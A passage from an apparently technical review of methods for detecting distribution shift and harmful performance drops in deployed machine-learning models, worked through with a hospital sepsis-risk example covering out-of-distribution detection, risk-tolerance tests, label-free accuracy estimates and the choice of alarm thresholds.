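In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed an early explanation, that familiar inputs need not lie where the density is highest. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but real sequences contain about 600 heads. They therefore tested whether likelihoods were typical rather than high, and this worked in several of the difficult cases.

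*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari et al., 2024) explains how a model can assign high likelihoods to images unlike its training data yet never generate any. A likelihood is a density, and probability is density multiplied by volume. Suppose a model spreads 99.9% of its probability over an interval of length 1 and 0.1% over another of length 0.0001. The density is about 1 in the long interval and 10 in the short one, yet only one in 1,000 generated values falls in the short one. Simple images vary in fewer ways, so they can occupy a similarly tiny volume. The paper's method accepts an input only if its likelihood is high and the model's density around it extends in enough directions. This method matched or beat the best earlier results from the same kinds of model.

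Even a perfect density model may not be the best detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking inputs by their true density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.855, because very low values also have low density but are almost never foreign. Ranking inputs from low to high gives 0.921, but the analyst must know in advance that foreign inputs tend to be high.

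### When OOD detection can be learned

A detector trained only on familiar data has to work on whatever foreign data it later receives. Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can come close to the best possible detector for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions if the pairs are unrestricted, because the two distributions can then overlap. For instance, if a new virus produces the same measurements as a bacterial infection, no score based on those measurements can tell the two groups of patients apart.

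Ruling out overlap isn't enough. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish two standards of success. The stricter is *uniform learnability*, which means the analyst can state in advance how many training cases are enough for a given accuracy. Under *non-uniform learnability*, a finite number is still enough, but it depends on the unknown distributions.

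| What the analyst can assume | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and a known limit on how abruptly either density changes | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | No, with two or more measurements | No |
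| No overlap, a convex familiar region and a familiar distribution with a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a known maximum size |

The gap shows why such assumptions help. If foreign inputs always lie more than a distance τ from the familiar region, nothing within τ of a training case can be foreign. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training case will therefore never accept a foreign one, and its false alarms become rarer as training cases fill the familiar region. If that region has a known maximum size, a predictable number of training cases will put nearly all familiar inputs within τ of at least one case. Without a gap, foreign inputs could lie arbitrarily close to any training case.

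The gap is an assumption about inputs nobody has collected, so the training data can't confirm that it exists. It seems plausible for a creatinine value in the wrong units, but not for the pregnant patient. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because their data happen to have favourable properties like these. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere, so different situations need different ones.

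### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

The ward usually cares less about whether a patient is unfamiliar than about whether the score is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose evaluating monitors on that basis. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the true one. *Out-of-model-scope detection* means rejecting the inputs outside this set. The scope belongs to one particular model, so a retrained model needs a new evaluation.

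Guérin and colleagues tested how many of a model's errors a monitor would miss if it identified foreign images perfectly. They combined three familiar datasets with 27 foreign ones and tested two models. Even when the foreign images belonged to new classes, the perfect monitor missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most tests, because the model also made errors on familiar images. The monitor missed more when the foreign images were altered versions of familiar ones.

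A novelty detector would probably miss a much larger share of the model's errors at a hospital, where unfamiliar cases are rarer than in these tests. Suppose 10 of the 500 daily patients are unlike those in the training data, and the model is wrong about all 10 and about 10% of the other 490. A perfect novelty detector would catch the 10 errors on unfamiliar patients and miss the other 49.

A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar input would also reject correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images by a factor of two, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so flagging all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. Six real monitors also ranked differently when judged on detecting novelty than when judged on catching errors, so a good result on novelty is a poor guide to which monitor catches the most errors.

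Under this standard, a monitor can be improved by fitting it only to the training cases the model gets right. Analysts usually fit it to all the training data. When Guérin and colleagues removed the cases the model got wrong, the share of errors that one simple monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, uses the same standard. However, evaluating a monitor by this standard requires true answers and covers only the kinds of error in the test data.

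### Strange scenes and failing robots

Work on robots also shows how loosely novelty and failure are connected. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, on five simulated tasks. The model failed in 43 of 100 ordinary episodes, in 83 when a black rectangle covered part of the image, and in none when the colours were altered. The improvement with altered colours is surprising, and all the runs used a single random seed, but the two strange conditions clearly had very different effects.

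Mahato and Ren also trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise the last steps before a failure. It reached an AUROC of 0.972 within failed episodes, but it gave 3.32 warnings per ordinary episode with the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from ordinary runs. They trained and tested it on the same tasks and starting positions, so the result doesn't show that it could predict failures in new situations. Its AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image shifted instead.

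One way to make novelty more relevant is to measure it only where it matters for the task. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) scores the relations between objects, such as the position of a gripper relative to the object it should pick up, and gives more weight to the relations that matter at each stage. On three real tasks, the method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative tested. Guessing would give 50%, and the method still makes many mistakes.

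Timing is another difficulty. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that detectors based on novelty tend to label a run a failure too early. Other failures become visible only later, such as when a robot confidently puts an object in the wrong place. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which gives this example, recommends using one detector that reacts quickly to erratic movement and another that checks over a longer period whether the robot is making progress.

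### What a novelty score can still be used for

Novelty scores are most useful when a false flag has minor consequences. The hospital could ask a nurse to read a flagged patient's record before anyone acts on the risk score. This would catch gross faults, such as a creatinine value of 88 entered in the wrong units, about 145 standard deviations above the mean. The nurse shouldn't treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a risk score is right.

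A novelty score can also help the hospital decide which outcomes to check. Besides its 100 random patients, it could check the ten most unusual ones each day and learn sooner about groups the model handles badly. It would have to leave those ten out of its estimate of the overall error rate, because they are not a random sample.

Flagged cases can also help improve the model. In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that computes a score from how it refines each planned movement. If the score stays above a threshold for several decisions in a row, a human takes over, and the recording of the human's recovery becomes training data for the next version.

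When people already know which kind of case the model wasn't fitted on, a rule that excludes those cases is more reliable than a score for how unfamiliar each input looks. The hospital knows it fitted its model without maternity patients, so it can record pregnancy at admission and withhold the sepsis score for pregnant patients.

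## Judging whether a change has made the model worse

The example hospital may find that its patients have changed and still not know whether its model makes more mistakes. Checked outcomes are the best evidence because they show the mistakes directly. Without them, the hospital can only estimate the number of mistakes, and every estimate depends on an assumption about how conditions have changed.

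### Testing whether risk has passed a tolerance

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad one prediction is, and a model's *risk* is its average loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. For predicted probabilities, a common loss is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If a model gives a patient a 20% chance of sepsis, the loss is 0.64 if the patient develops sepsis and 0.04 if not.

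Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the null hypothesis

R_new ≤ R_ref + ε,

where R_ref is the risk under normal conditions, R_new the risk in use and ε the tolerance. Suppose the hospital sets a tolerance of 3 percentage points, so that its limit is 13%. The usual winter rise to 12.5% is then acceptable, and a rise to 15% is harmful. A shift that leaves the risk below 13% counts as harmless, however much the inputs have changed.

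The hospital knows neither risk exactly, so the test computes an upper confidence bound on R_ref from labelled cases that the model was not fitted to, and a lower confidence bound on R_new that it updates with each checked outcome. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus ε. The lower bound is *time-uniform*, which means that it has a high probability of staying below the true risk throughout monitoring, however long it lasts. The betting methods described earlier can supply this bound, which is the lowest error rate that the gambler's winnings have not yet ruled out. If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method needs independent cases and a loss with a known maximum, but the distribution may keep changing.

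A small reference sample makes the test insensitive. If the model got 100 of 1,000 reference cases wrong, the upper bound on its normal error rate is about 12%, and the lower bound on its current rate has to pass 15% before the alarm sounds. A rise to exactly 15% would probably never set it off. With 10,000 reference cases, the upper bound falls to 10.6% and the alarm threshold to 13.6%. Detecting a rise to 15% would still take about 4,500 checked outcomes, or 45 days, while a rise to 20% would take about 240 outcomes. The CUSUM described earlier detected the rise to 15% in three days because it tested for any departure from 10%, and showing that the rise also exceeds a tolerance takes much more evidence. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected delay for a related method that is also shorter when the rise is larger.

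Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their test on handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points for the rise in error rate. They took a network trained on clean digits and tested it on clean, blurred, shifted and scribbled-over ones. Only the shifted digits consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, although shifting looks like the mildest of these changes to a human eye. In a second experiment they added three strengths of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest was consistently harmful. A test for any change at all could have raised an alarm for all of these changes.

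The test is slow to detect when a model that first did well gets worse, because R_new is the average risk since monitoring began if the distribution may vary. Suppose the hospital's model errs on 10% of patients for 100 days and then on 20%. The average since the start won't reach 13.6% for another 56 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test with every case, as e-detectors do with bets. If each test has a false-alarm probability of 5%, this guarantees an average of only 20 cases between false alarms, so the hospital would need far stricter tests, which take longer to detect a change.

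Timans and colleagues bet on whether the current risk, rather than the average so far, exceeds a fixed limit. The method needs each outcome before the next case arrives, and a single long bet still reacts slowly to a late change. Using only recent cases shortens the delay but makes false alarms more likely. On satellite photographs spanning several years and records of a ship's turbine wearing out, the method was the fastest of those that controlled false alarms. A plain running average of the losses was sometimes faster, but it raised alarms before the risk had passed the limit.

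### Late outcomes and the choice of cases to check

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can take labels in batches, so late outcomes delay the alarm but don't invalidate it. If a model predicts death within 14 days, the hospital will score 7,000 more patients after a change before the first 14-day follow-up ends.

A subtler problem arises when some outcomes are known sooner than others. Three days after admission, the staff know which patients have died, but not which will survive the full 14 days. If they count each outcome as soon as they know it, the newest data consist entirely of deaths, and the model appears to have underestimated everyone's risk. They should wait until 14 days have passed for all the patients admitted on a given day, then count them together.

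Staff should check a random sample of cases. If they check only the patients whom the model flagged, they will never find a missed case of sepsis. They may sample some groups more heavily if they correct for it. Suppose the hospital checks 50 younger patients and 50 patients over seventy each day, to learn more about the group on which the model does worse. If the model's error rates for the two groups are 5% and 20%, the error rate in the sample will be about 12.5%, although the rate across all patients is still 10%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all patients corrects this: ⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 20% = 10%. The standard deviation of this estimate is 2.8 points, slightly lower than the 3 points for a simple random sample of 100. The weights have to follow the current mix of patients, or the estimate will not reflect an influx of older ones.

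### Forecast breakdown

Economists have a similar test for forecasting models. In *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (2009), Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi define a *forecast breakdown* as out-of-sample performance significantly worse than the model's performance on the data it was fitted to. For each new forecast they calculate the *surprise loss*, which is the forecast's loss minus the average loss on the fitting data. If nothing has changed, surprise losses should average about zero. The test divides their average by a standard error that allows for correlation between neighbouring forecasts.

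Suppose the hospital's model got 9% of its training cases wrong and gets 70 of 500 new ones wrong, or 14%. The average surprise loss is the difference, 0.05. If the cases are independent, its standard error is about 0.016, so the average is 3.2 standard errors above zero. Some of that difference may come from overfitting, since models usually do a little better on their training data than on new data.

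Giacomini and Rossi also predict breakdowns by looking for variables that rise before surprise losses do. They found a breakdown in forecasts of American inflation based on the relation between unemployment and inflation, the relation behind the Lucas critique. They linked the breakdown to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates. A hospital could check whether its model's errors tend to follow staff shortages or changes in guidelines. The basic test is designed for one fixed stretch of forecasts and isn't meant to be repeated every evening.

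### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

If people acted on a prediction, the recorded outcome may not show whether the prediction was right, although everything so far assumes that it does. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of septic shock, and 40 of them would develop it under ordinary care. Doctors see the scores and give all 100 early antibiotics, which prevent half the cases. The records now show 20 cases, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital corrected the model to match, similar patients would get a score of 20%, and doctors might not give them early antibiotics. Without that treatment, 40 in every 100 would go into shock.

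Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, call this the problem of confounding medical interventions. Their example is TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and more often. Doctors' use of its alerts also depended on their earlier experience with them, so the alerts' effect on outcomes is likely to change over time.

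Measuring errors only in untreated patients excludes outcomes altered by treatment, but the error rate in that group still depends on how much doctors trust the model, because they mostly leave low-risk patients untreated. Suppose the model errs on 5% of 400 low-risk patients and 30% of 100 high-risk patients, or 10% overall. If doctors treat 20 of the high-risk patients, the error rate among the untreated is 9.2%. If they come to trust the model and treat 90, the rate falls to 5.6%, even though the model hasn't improved.

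Feng and colleagues therefore compare untreated patients with others who had the same predicted risk. They ask whether, say, 20% of the untreated patients with a score of 20% still have the event. This comparison does not depend on how many patients doctors treat at each score, provided that one of two assumptions holds:

- *Conditional exchangeability:* among patients with the same score, and the same values of any other recorded factors the analyst includes, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
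- *Time-constant selection bias:* doctors may use information that nobody records, but the resulting difference between untreated patients and all patients with the same score stays constant.

For example, doctors might treat the patients who look unwell, so that the untreated patients with a score of 40% have a risk of only 30%. If the risk among the untreated later rises to 40%, and the doctors' selection still makes it 10 points lower than the risk for everyone with that score, then the risk for everyone has risen from 40% to 50%. Data from untreated patients would therefore understate the risk at both times but correctly show that it rose by 10 points.

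The monitoring method is a version of CUSUM. For each untreated patient, it subtracts the predicted risk from the outcome, so a patient scored at 20% adds 0.8 if the event happens and −0.2 if it doesn't. These differences average zero while the predictions are sound. The method tracks their largest total, positive or negative, from any starting date. It also tracks totals weighted by the predicted risk, because overestimates for some patients could otherwise cancel underestimates for others. The alarm limit is set by repeatedly simulating outcomes for the same sequence of patients as if nothing had changed, so a change in the mix of untreated patients doesn't set off an alarm by itself. The limit controls the chance of any false alarm over a planned monitoring period, but in simulations that chance exceeded the intended 10% when the initial calibration sample was small.

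Doctors' trust in the model can delay detection even when the assumptions hold. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the relation between measurements and outcome changed most for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later, because few such patients remained untreated. Trust made little difference when the relation changed just as much for low-risk patients. Feng and colleagues also broke the second assumption by having doctors rely more on unrecorded information once the model deteriorated. The chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%.

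They then applied the method to past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. A model fitted to data from January 2018 to May 2019 predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, and patients counted as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring started in December 2019 with a false-alarm probability of 20%. The chart began to climb in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. Feng and colleagues list several possible causes, including a different mix of patients during the pandemic and a change in how the department gave the drugs. The change in how the drugs were given complicates the result because it could also have altered which patients went untreated, violating the assumption behind the test.

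A second model, retrained after every ten patients, triggered no alarm. But its monitoring began only in October 2020, so it wasn't tested on the same change. The simulations give better evidence on retraining, because in them the retrained model often recovered from a small shift before the monitor had enough data to raise an alarm.

When neither assumption is believable, the hospital may have to collect better data. Feng and colleagues mention withholding the model's advice for a random selection of patients, where that is ethical. Doctors would still treat many of these patients, but the scores would no longer influence which ones.

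### Two worlds with the same inputs

For many models, outcomes are never available promptly. In general, the inputs alone are not enough to detect a loss of accuracy, as a small example proves. Suppose a model takes one input, x, which is 1 for patients with a fever and 0 for the rest. The outcome y is 1 if the patient has a bacterial infection and 0 otherwise. The model predicts that y equals x.

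| | Chance that y = 1 with fever | Chance that y = 1 without fever | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Second world | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |

Fever is equally common in both worlds. Because the inputs have the same distribution in both, any test that uses only the inputs is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. If the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time in the first world, where the model works as intended, it detects the failure at most 5% of the time in the second. A larger sample doesn't help, since it too has the same distribution in both worlds.

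The argument also applies to tests on the model's predictions, its confidence and its internal features, because the model computes all of these from the inputs. If half the patients have a fever, even the total number of infections is the same in both worlds. But checking ten outcomes would almost certainly show which world is the real one, because the model would make about one error in the first and nine in the second.

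Such a complete reversal is unlikely in a hospital, but the same reasoning applies to any milder concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without assumptions about the shift, estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best possible predictor for those data. A method that works without labels must therefore assume that cases like the second world do not occur.

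### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest method assumes that the model's confidence remains correct. If the model is on average 84% confident in its answers about this week's patients, the hospital estimates that 84% of those answers are right.

Garg and colleagues proposed a more robust version, *average thresholded confidence*. The analyst uses labelled reference data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. The hospital's model is wrong for 10% of reference patients, so the analyst chooses the threshold that 10% of them fall below. If 18% of new patients fall below it, the estimated error rate is 18%. The method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on shifted versions of several standard datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

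Both methods fail if a model becomes less accurate without becoming less confident. In the two-worlds example, the model is 90% confident in both worlds, so the estimate is right in the first and off by 80 points in the second. This also happens when only the inputs change. For the clouded satellite pictures described at the start, an estimate based on the models' confidence would probably have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

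### Training a second model to find the errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate how large the first model's error will be on each case. This can be easier than the original task. If the first model does badly on certain groups of patients, for example, the second only has to recognise those groups.

The estimates are usually poor, so the method uses them only to separate cases with large errors from the rest. On labelled reference data, the analyst looks for two thresholds, one for the true error and one for the estimated error, that catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. In use, the method tracks the share of cases it flags, subtracts the share of reference cases it flagged wrongly, and allows for chance with bounds like those of Podkopaev and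 Ramdas. Suppose the second model flags 100 of 1,000 reference patients, 20 of them wrongly. If it later flags 180 of 1,000, the estimated share of patients with correctly flagged large errors has risen from 8% to 16%.

Amoukou and colleagues tested this on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and a health survey. They removed most or all of one group from each model's training data and then gradually brought the group back, which produced more than 7,000 shifts. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison is uneven because each method was scored against its own list of harmful shifts, made up of those for which it raised an alarm when given the true errors.

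Natural changes were harder to detect. The researchers fitted a model of people's incomes to 2014 census data from each American state and applied it to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the change, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that false flags don't become more common in use. This held in about half of the experiments, and in the others the increase was usually small, often less than one percentage point. A shift that brings in many patients who look difficult but whom the model scores correctly would break the assumption and could cause a false alarm. The method can also miss a harmful change. If a new virus causes errors among patients who used to be easy to score, the second model is unlikely to flag them.

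### Models that agree on old data and disagree on new

Training data often fit several models equally well. Suppose fever and a high lactate level nearly always occurred together in the training patients. One model might rely on fever and another on lactate, and both would be wrong for 10% of patients. If a new illness causes fever with normal lactate, the models start to disagree. When two models give opposite yes-or-no answers, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 30% of patients, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one model is wrong for 15% or more, though the disagreement does not show which one.

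For each batch of new inputs, Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan published in 2023, trains further models to agree with the deployed model on the training data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the batch. It raises an alarm if they disagree with the deployed model more than they do on a batch of familiar cases. The drawback is that the hospital has to keep its training data and train new models for every check.

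Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a cheaper method called D3M. It works in three steps:

1. The analyst trains a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single output. The average of that distribution gives the model's ordinary prediction.
2. For a batch of familiar cases, the computer draws many alternative sets of predictions from the distribution. It records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the ordinary predictions, and repeats this for many batches.
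3. It does the same for a batch of new cases, and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is above the 90th percentile of the familiar ones.

Nguyen and colleagues compared methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from other hospitals, new photographs collected to resemble those in CIFAR-10, and lymph node slides from another hospital. The table gives the share of batches in which each method detected the shift, with false alarms limited to 10%.

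| Method | Heart, 10 cases | Heart, 50 | Photographs, 10 | Photographs, 50 | Slides, 10 | Slides, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Domain classifier | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

The disagreement methods did much better on the photographs, where the shift was subtle, and needed only ten slides to detect most changes of hospital. D3M's results varied considerably between training runs. With 50 heart patients, its detection rate averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 33 points, so a hospital that trained it once could end up with a monitor far worse than average.

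They also tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days for patients in general internal medicine. After fitting the model to data from before 2018, they applied it to each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the alternatives. They then fitted a model to patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups in which older patients were increasingly common. Performance fell clearly, and every method, including D3M, detected the change. The results from the later half-years are therefore the better evidence that D3M can tell harmless changes from harmful ones.

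D3M's theoretical guarantees assume that the true relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, so they don't cover concept drift. In the two-worlds example, the inputs are the same in both worlds, so the disagreement is the same too. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the method can fail under covariate shift. If the deployed model fits the old data loosely, many alternative models fit about as well, and some may already disagree with it more on familiar patients than any alternative does on new ones. The chance of detecting a harmful shift is then of the same order as the false-alarm rate, however many cases the hospital collects. This failure is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

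### A few real labels and many model-made ones

A hospital with some checked outcomes can use a second model to get more out of them. This is the idea behind *prediction-powered risk monitoring*, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed from Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. A labelling model guesses the outcome of every case, and the real labels correct its bias. The estimated risk is

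η · (apparent risk on unchecked cases) + (true risk on checked cases) − η · (apparent risk on checked cases),

where the apparent risk is the risk calculated from the guessed outcomes and η sets how much weight the guesses get.

Suppose η = 1 and the hospital's model, judged by the guesses, has an error rate of 14% on the 400 unchecked patients and 13% on the 100 checked ones. The real outcomes show that its error rate on the checked patients was 11%. The guesses overstated that rate by 2 percentage points, so we subtract 2 points from 14% to get an estimate of 12% for all patients.

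The estimate is right on average however bad the labelling model is, provided the checked patients are a random sample of the same population as the unchecked patients. Good guesses make it more precise. If the correlation between apparent and true errors is 0.8 and the hospital chooses the best η, the standard deviation of the daily estimate falls from 3 percentage points to 2.1. Getting that precision from real outcomes alone would take about 205 checks. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation falls only to 2.9. The method estimates the best η from past data, so it can give little or no weight to an unhelpful labelling model.

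Zhang and colleagues gave the monitor one real label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, and allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%. In one experiment they slowly added noise to photographs, so that the risk passed its limit at step 600. The monitor that combined real and model-made labels raised its alarm at about step 760, and the one that used only real labels did so at about step 800. A third monitor, which used a stand-in for the loss instead of labels, raised no alarm. In a test on a question-answering model, the risk passed its limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with model-made labels and 530 without them. In a separate run without a harmful change, false alarms stayed below their target throughout.

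The guesses thus shortened the delay by about 40 checked outcomes (20%) in the first experiment and 30 (12%) in the second. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms. In the question-answering test, the average alarm time ranged from step 509 with the weakest of five models to step 450 with the strongest. But the guesses also widen the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the confidence bound, so they speed up detection only if the gain in precision outweighs this effect.

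The method still fails if the real labels are misleading, either because staff check only the patients whose records are easy to read or because treatment has changed the outcomes. With properly sampled labels, however, the method can distinguish the two worlds. Suppose the labelling model also labels every fever as an infection. Its labels always match the deployed model's predictions, so the apparent error rate is zero in both worlds. In the second world, about 90% of the checked predictions are wrong, so the estimate is 0 + 90% − 0, or 90%.

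## Setting alarm thresholds and planning the response

Conventional alarm limits, such as a p-value of 5%, do not reflect how much harm a false or late alarm does, or who will respond to it. The hospital can choose better limits by roughly estimating the harm from each.

### Pricing false alarms and delay

The daily error count is the simplest case. Suppose investigating a false alarm takes 20 hours of staff time, and the hospital values the harm from each extra wrong score at one hour. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% produces 25 extra wrong scores a day, so each day of delay costs 25 hours. If such a rise happens twice a year, the possible limits compare like this:

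| Errors in 100 checks that raise an alarm | False alarms a year | Days to detect a rise to 15% | Yearly cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.6 | 2.3 | 407 |
| 17 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 303 |
| 18 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 284 |
| 19 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 341 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 484 |

A limit of 18 gives the lowest total loss, measured in hours of staff time. If each wrong score counted as four hours instead of one, the best limit would be 16. The calculation needs only the ratio between the harm of a wrong score and the harm of a false alarm, so the hospital doesn't have to convert a missed case of sepsis into staff hours. It can ask its doctors how many false alarms they would accept to learn of a change one day sooner.

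The frequency of harmful changes is harder to estimate, because most hospitals have seen few of them, but the best limit doesn't depend much on this frequency. If the error rate rose only once in two years, the best limit would be 19, and keeping it at 18 would waste about 16 hours a year.

For CUSUM, the same reasoning gives a formula. Let A be the average run length (the mean number of cases before a false alarm), F the cost of a false alarm, r the chance that a harmful change begins at any given case, L the cost of each case of delay, and D the average rise of the running sum after a change. The cost per case is roughly

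F/A + r · L · ln(A)/D,

and it is lowest when

A = F · D/(r · L).

The hospital checks 36,500 cases a year, so r is 2/36,500, and L is 25 hours divided by 100 checks, or 0.25. With F at 20 and D at 0.0122, the best run length is about 17,800 cases, or one false alarm every 178 days. Detection would then take about three and a half days, and the yearly total would be roughly 220 hours, compared with 284 for the best daily limit.

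### Thresholds for single patients

A threshold on one patient's risk score also follows from costs. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true case and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting on a patient with risk p is worthwhile when p · B exceeds (1 − p) · C, so the threshold t satisfies

t/(1 − t) = C/B.

If catching one case of sepsis is worth nine needless reviews, the threshold is 10%. *Predicting Prolonged Apnea During Nurse-Administered Procedural Sedation* explains that at a threshold of 50%, avoiding a false alarm matters as much as catching a true case.

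The *net benefit* of a set of alerts counts the true ones and subtracts the false ones at this exchange rate:

net benefit = (true alerts − false alerts · t/(1 − t)) / patients.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 150 patients, 60 of them correctly. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is (60 − 90/9)/1,000, or 0.05, which is as good as catching 50 cases with no false alerts. The model is worth using because flagging nobody and flagging everybody both have a net benefit of zero. If everybody is flagged, the 900 false alerts, each weighted by 1/9, cancel the 100 true ones. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* traces the formula to an 1884 paper by Peirce.

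This calculation assumes that someone has time to answer every alert. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of alerts for palliative care, instead sets the threshold by the share of patients the hospital wants flagged, because that share determines how many staff are needed. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review, also recommends considering staff and intensive-care beds when choosing the threshold, and checking how the best threshold changes as they become scarce.

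If the example hospital's nurses can review only 25 of the 500 daily patients, they can take the 25 with the highest scores. Suppose the lowest of those scores is 14%. Patients who score between 10% and 14% then miss a review that would have been worth its cost, which is an argument for hiring another nurse. The hospital should compute both thresholds because the gap between them shows how much it loses by being short of staff.

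Daily averages can also hide a shortage. A nurse who can review six patients an hour can keep up with five alerts an hour. If a change in the patients raises alerts to nine an hour, the backlog grows by three every hour. After four hours, 12 patients are waiting, and the last of them will wait two more hours.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Among 10,000 inputs, 10 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 9.5 of them on average. It also flags about 500 of the 9,990 familiar inputs, so only about 2% of its flags are correct.

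At the example hospital, 10,000 inputs arrive in 20 days. The detector would flag about 25 patients a day, and one flag would be right every two days. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each flag, reviewing them would take more than four hours a day.

With π for the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, s for the share of those that the detector catches and f for the share of familiar inputs that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

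πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Improving the catch rate, s, would hardly help here, because even a perfect rate would add only half a correct flag per 10,000 inputs. For half the flags to be correct, the hospital would have to cut the false alarm rate, f, from 5% to less than 0.1%. A stricter threshold can do that, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar inputs.

The same detector is much more informative after a real break. If a new virus makes 10% of patients unfamiliar, it flags about 70 of the 500 daily patients, and 68% of those flags are right. The daily total normally averages 25, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a total of 70 would be obvious on the first day. The hospital should set a threshold on the daily total as well as on each patient's score, because a sudden jump in the total is strong evidence that something has happened to many patients, even though a single flag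 is weak evidence about one.

### Testing a monitor before relying on it

A monitor makes assumptions of its own, and the hospital can test it on old records before relying on it. In the first test, the team runs the monitor over data from a long period with no known change, counts the alarms, and adjusts the threshold until false alarms are as rare as planned. This needs a lot of data, because a monitor that averages one false alarm per 100 days still has a 5% chance of raising none in 300 days.

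Once the threshold is fixed, the team can replay past breaks, such as the arrival of Covid-19 or a change of laboratory equipment, to see how quickly the monitor would have detected them. The team feeds in the records in their original order and releases each outcome only on the date when staff learned it. Otherwise the monitor will seem faster than it could have been.

Most hospitals have few past breaks to replay, so they also need artificial ones. The team might multiply creatinine by 88 in 1%, 10% and then all of the records, add copies of older patients' records, or alter outcomes until the model's error rate reaches 12%, 15% or 20%. It should start each change on many different dates, because the detection delay varies by chance. It should record the average delay, the slowest detections and the misses.

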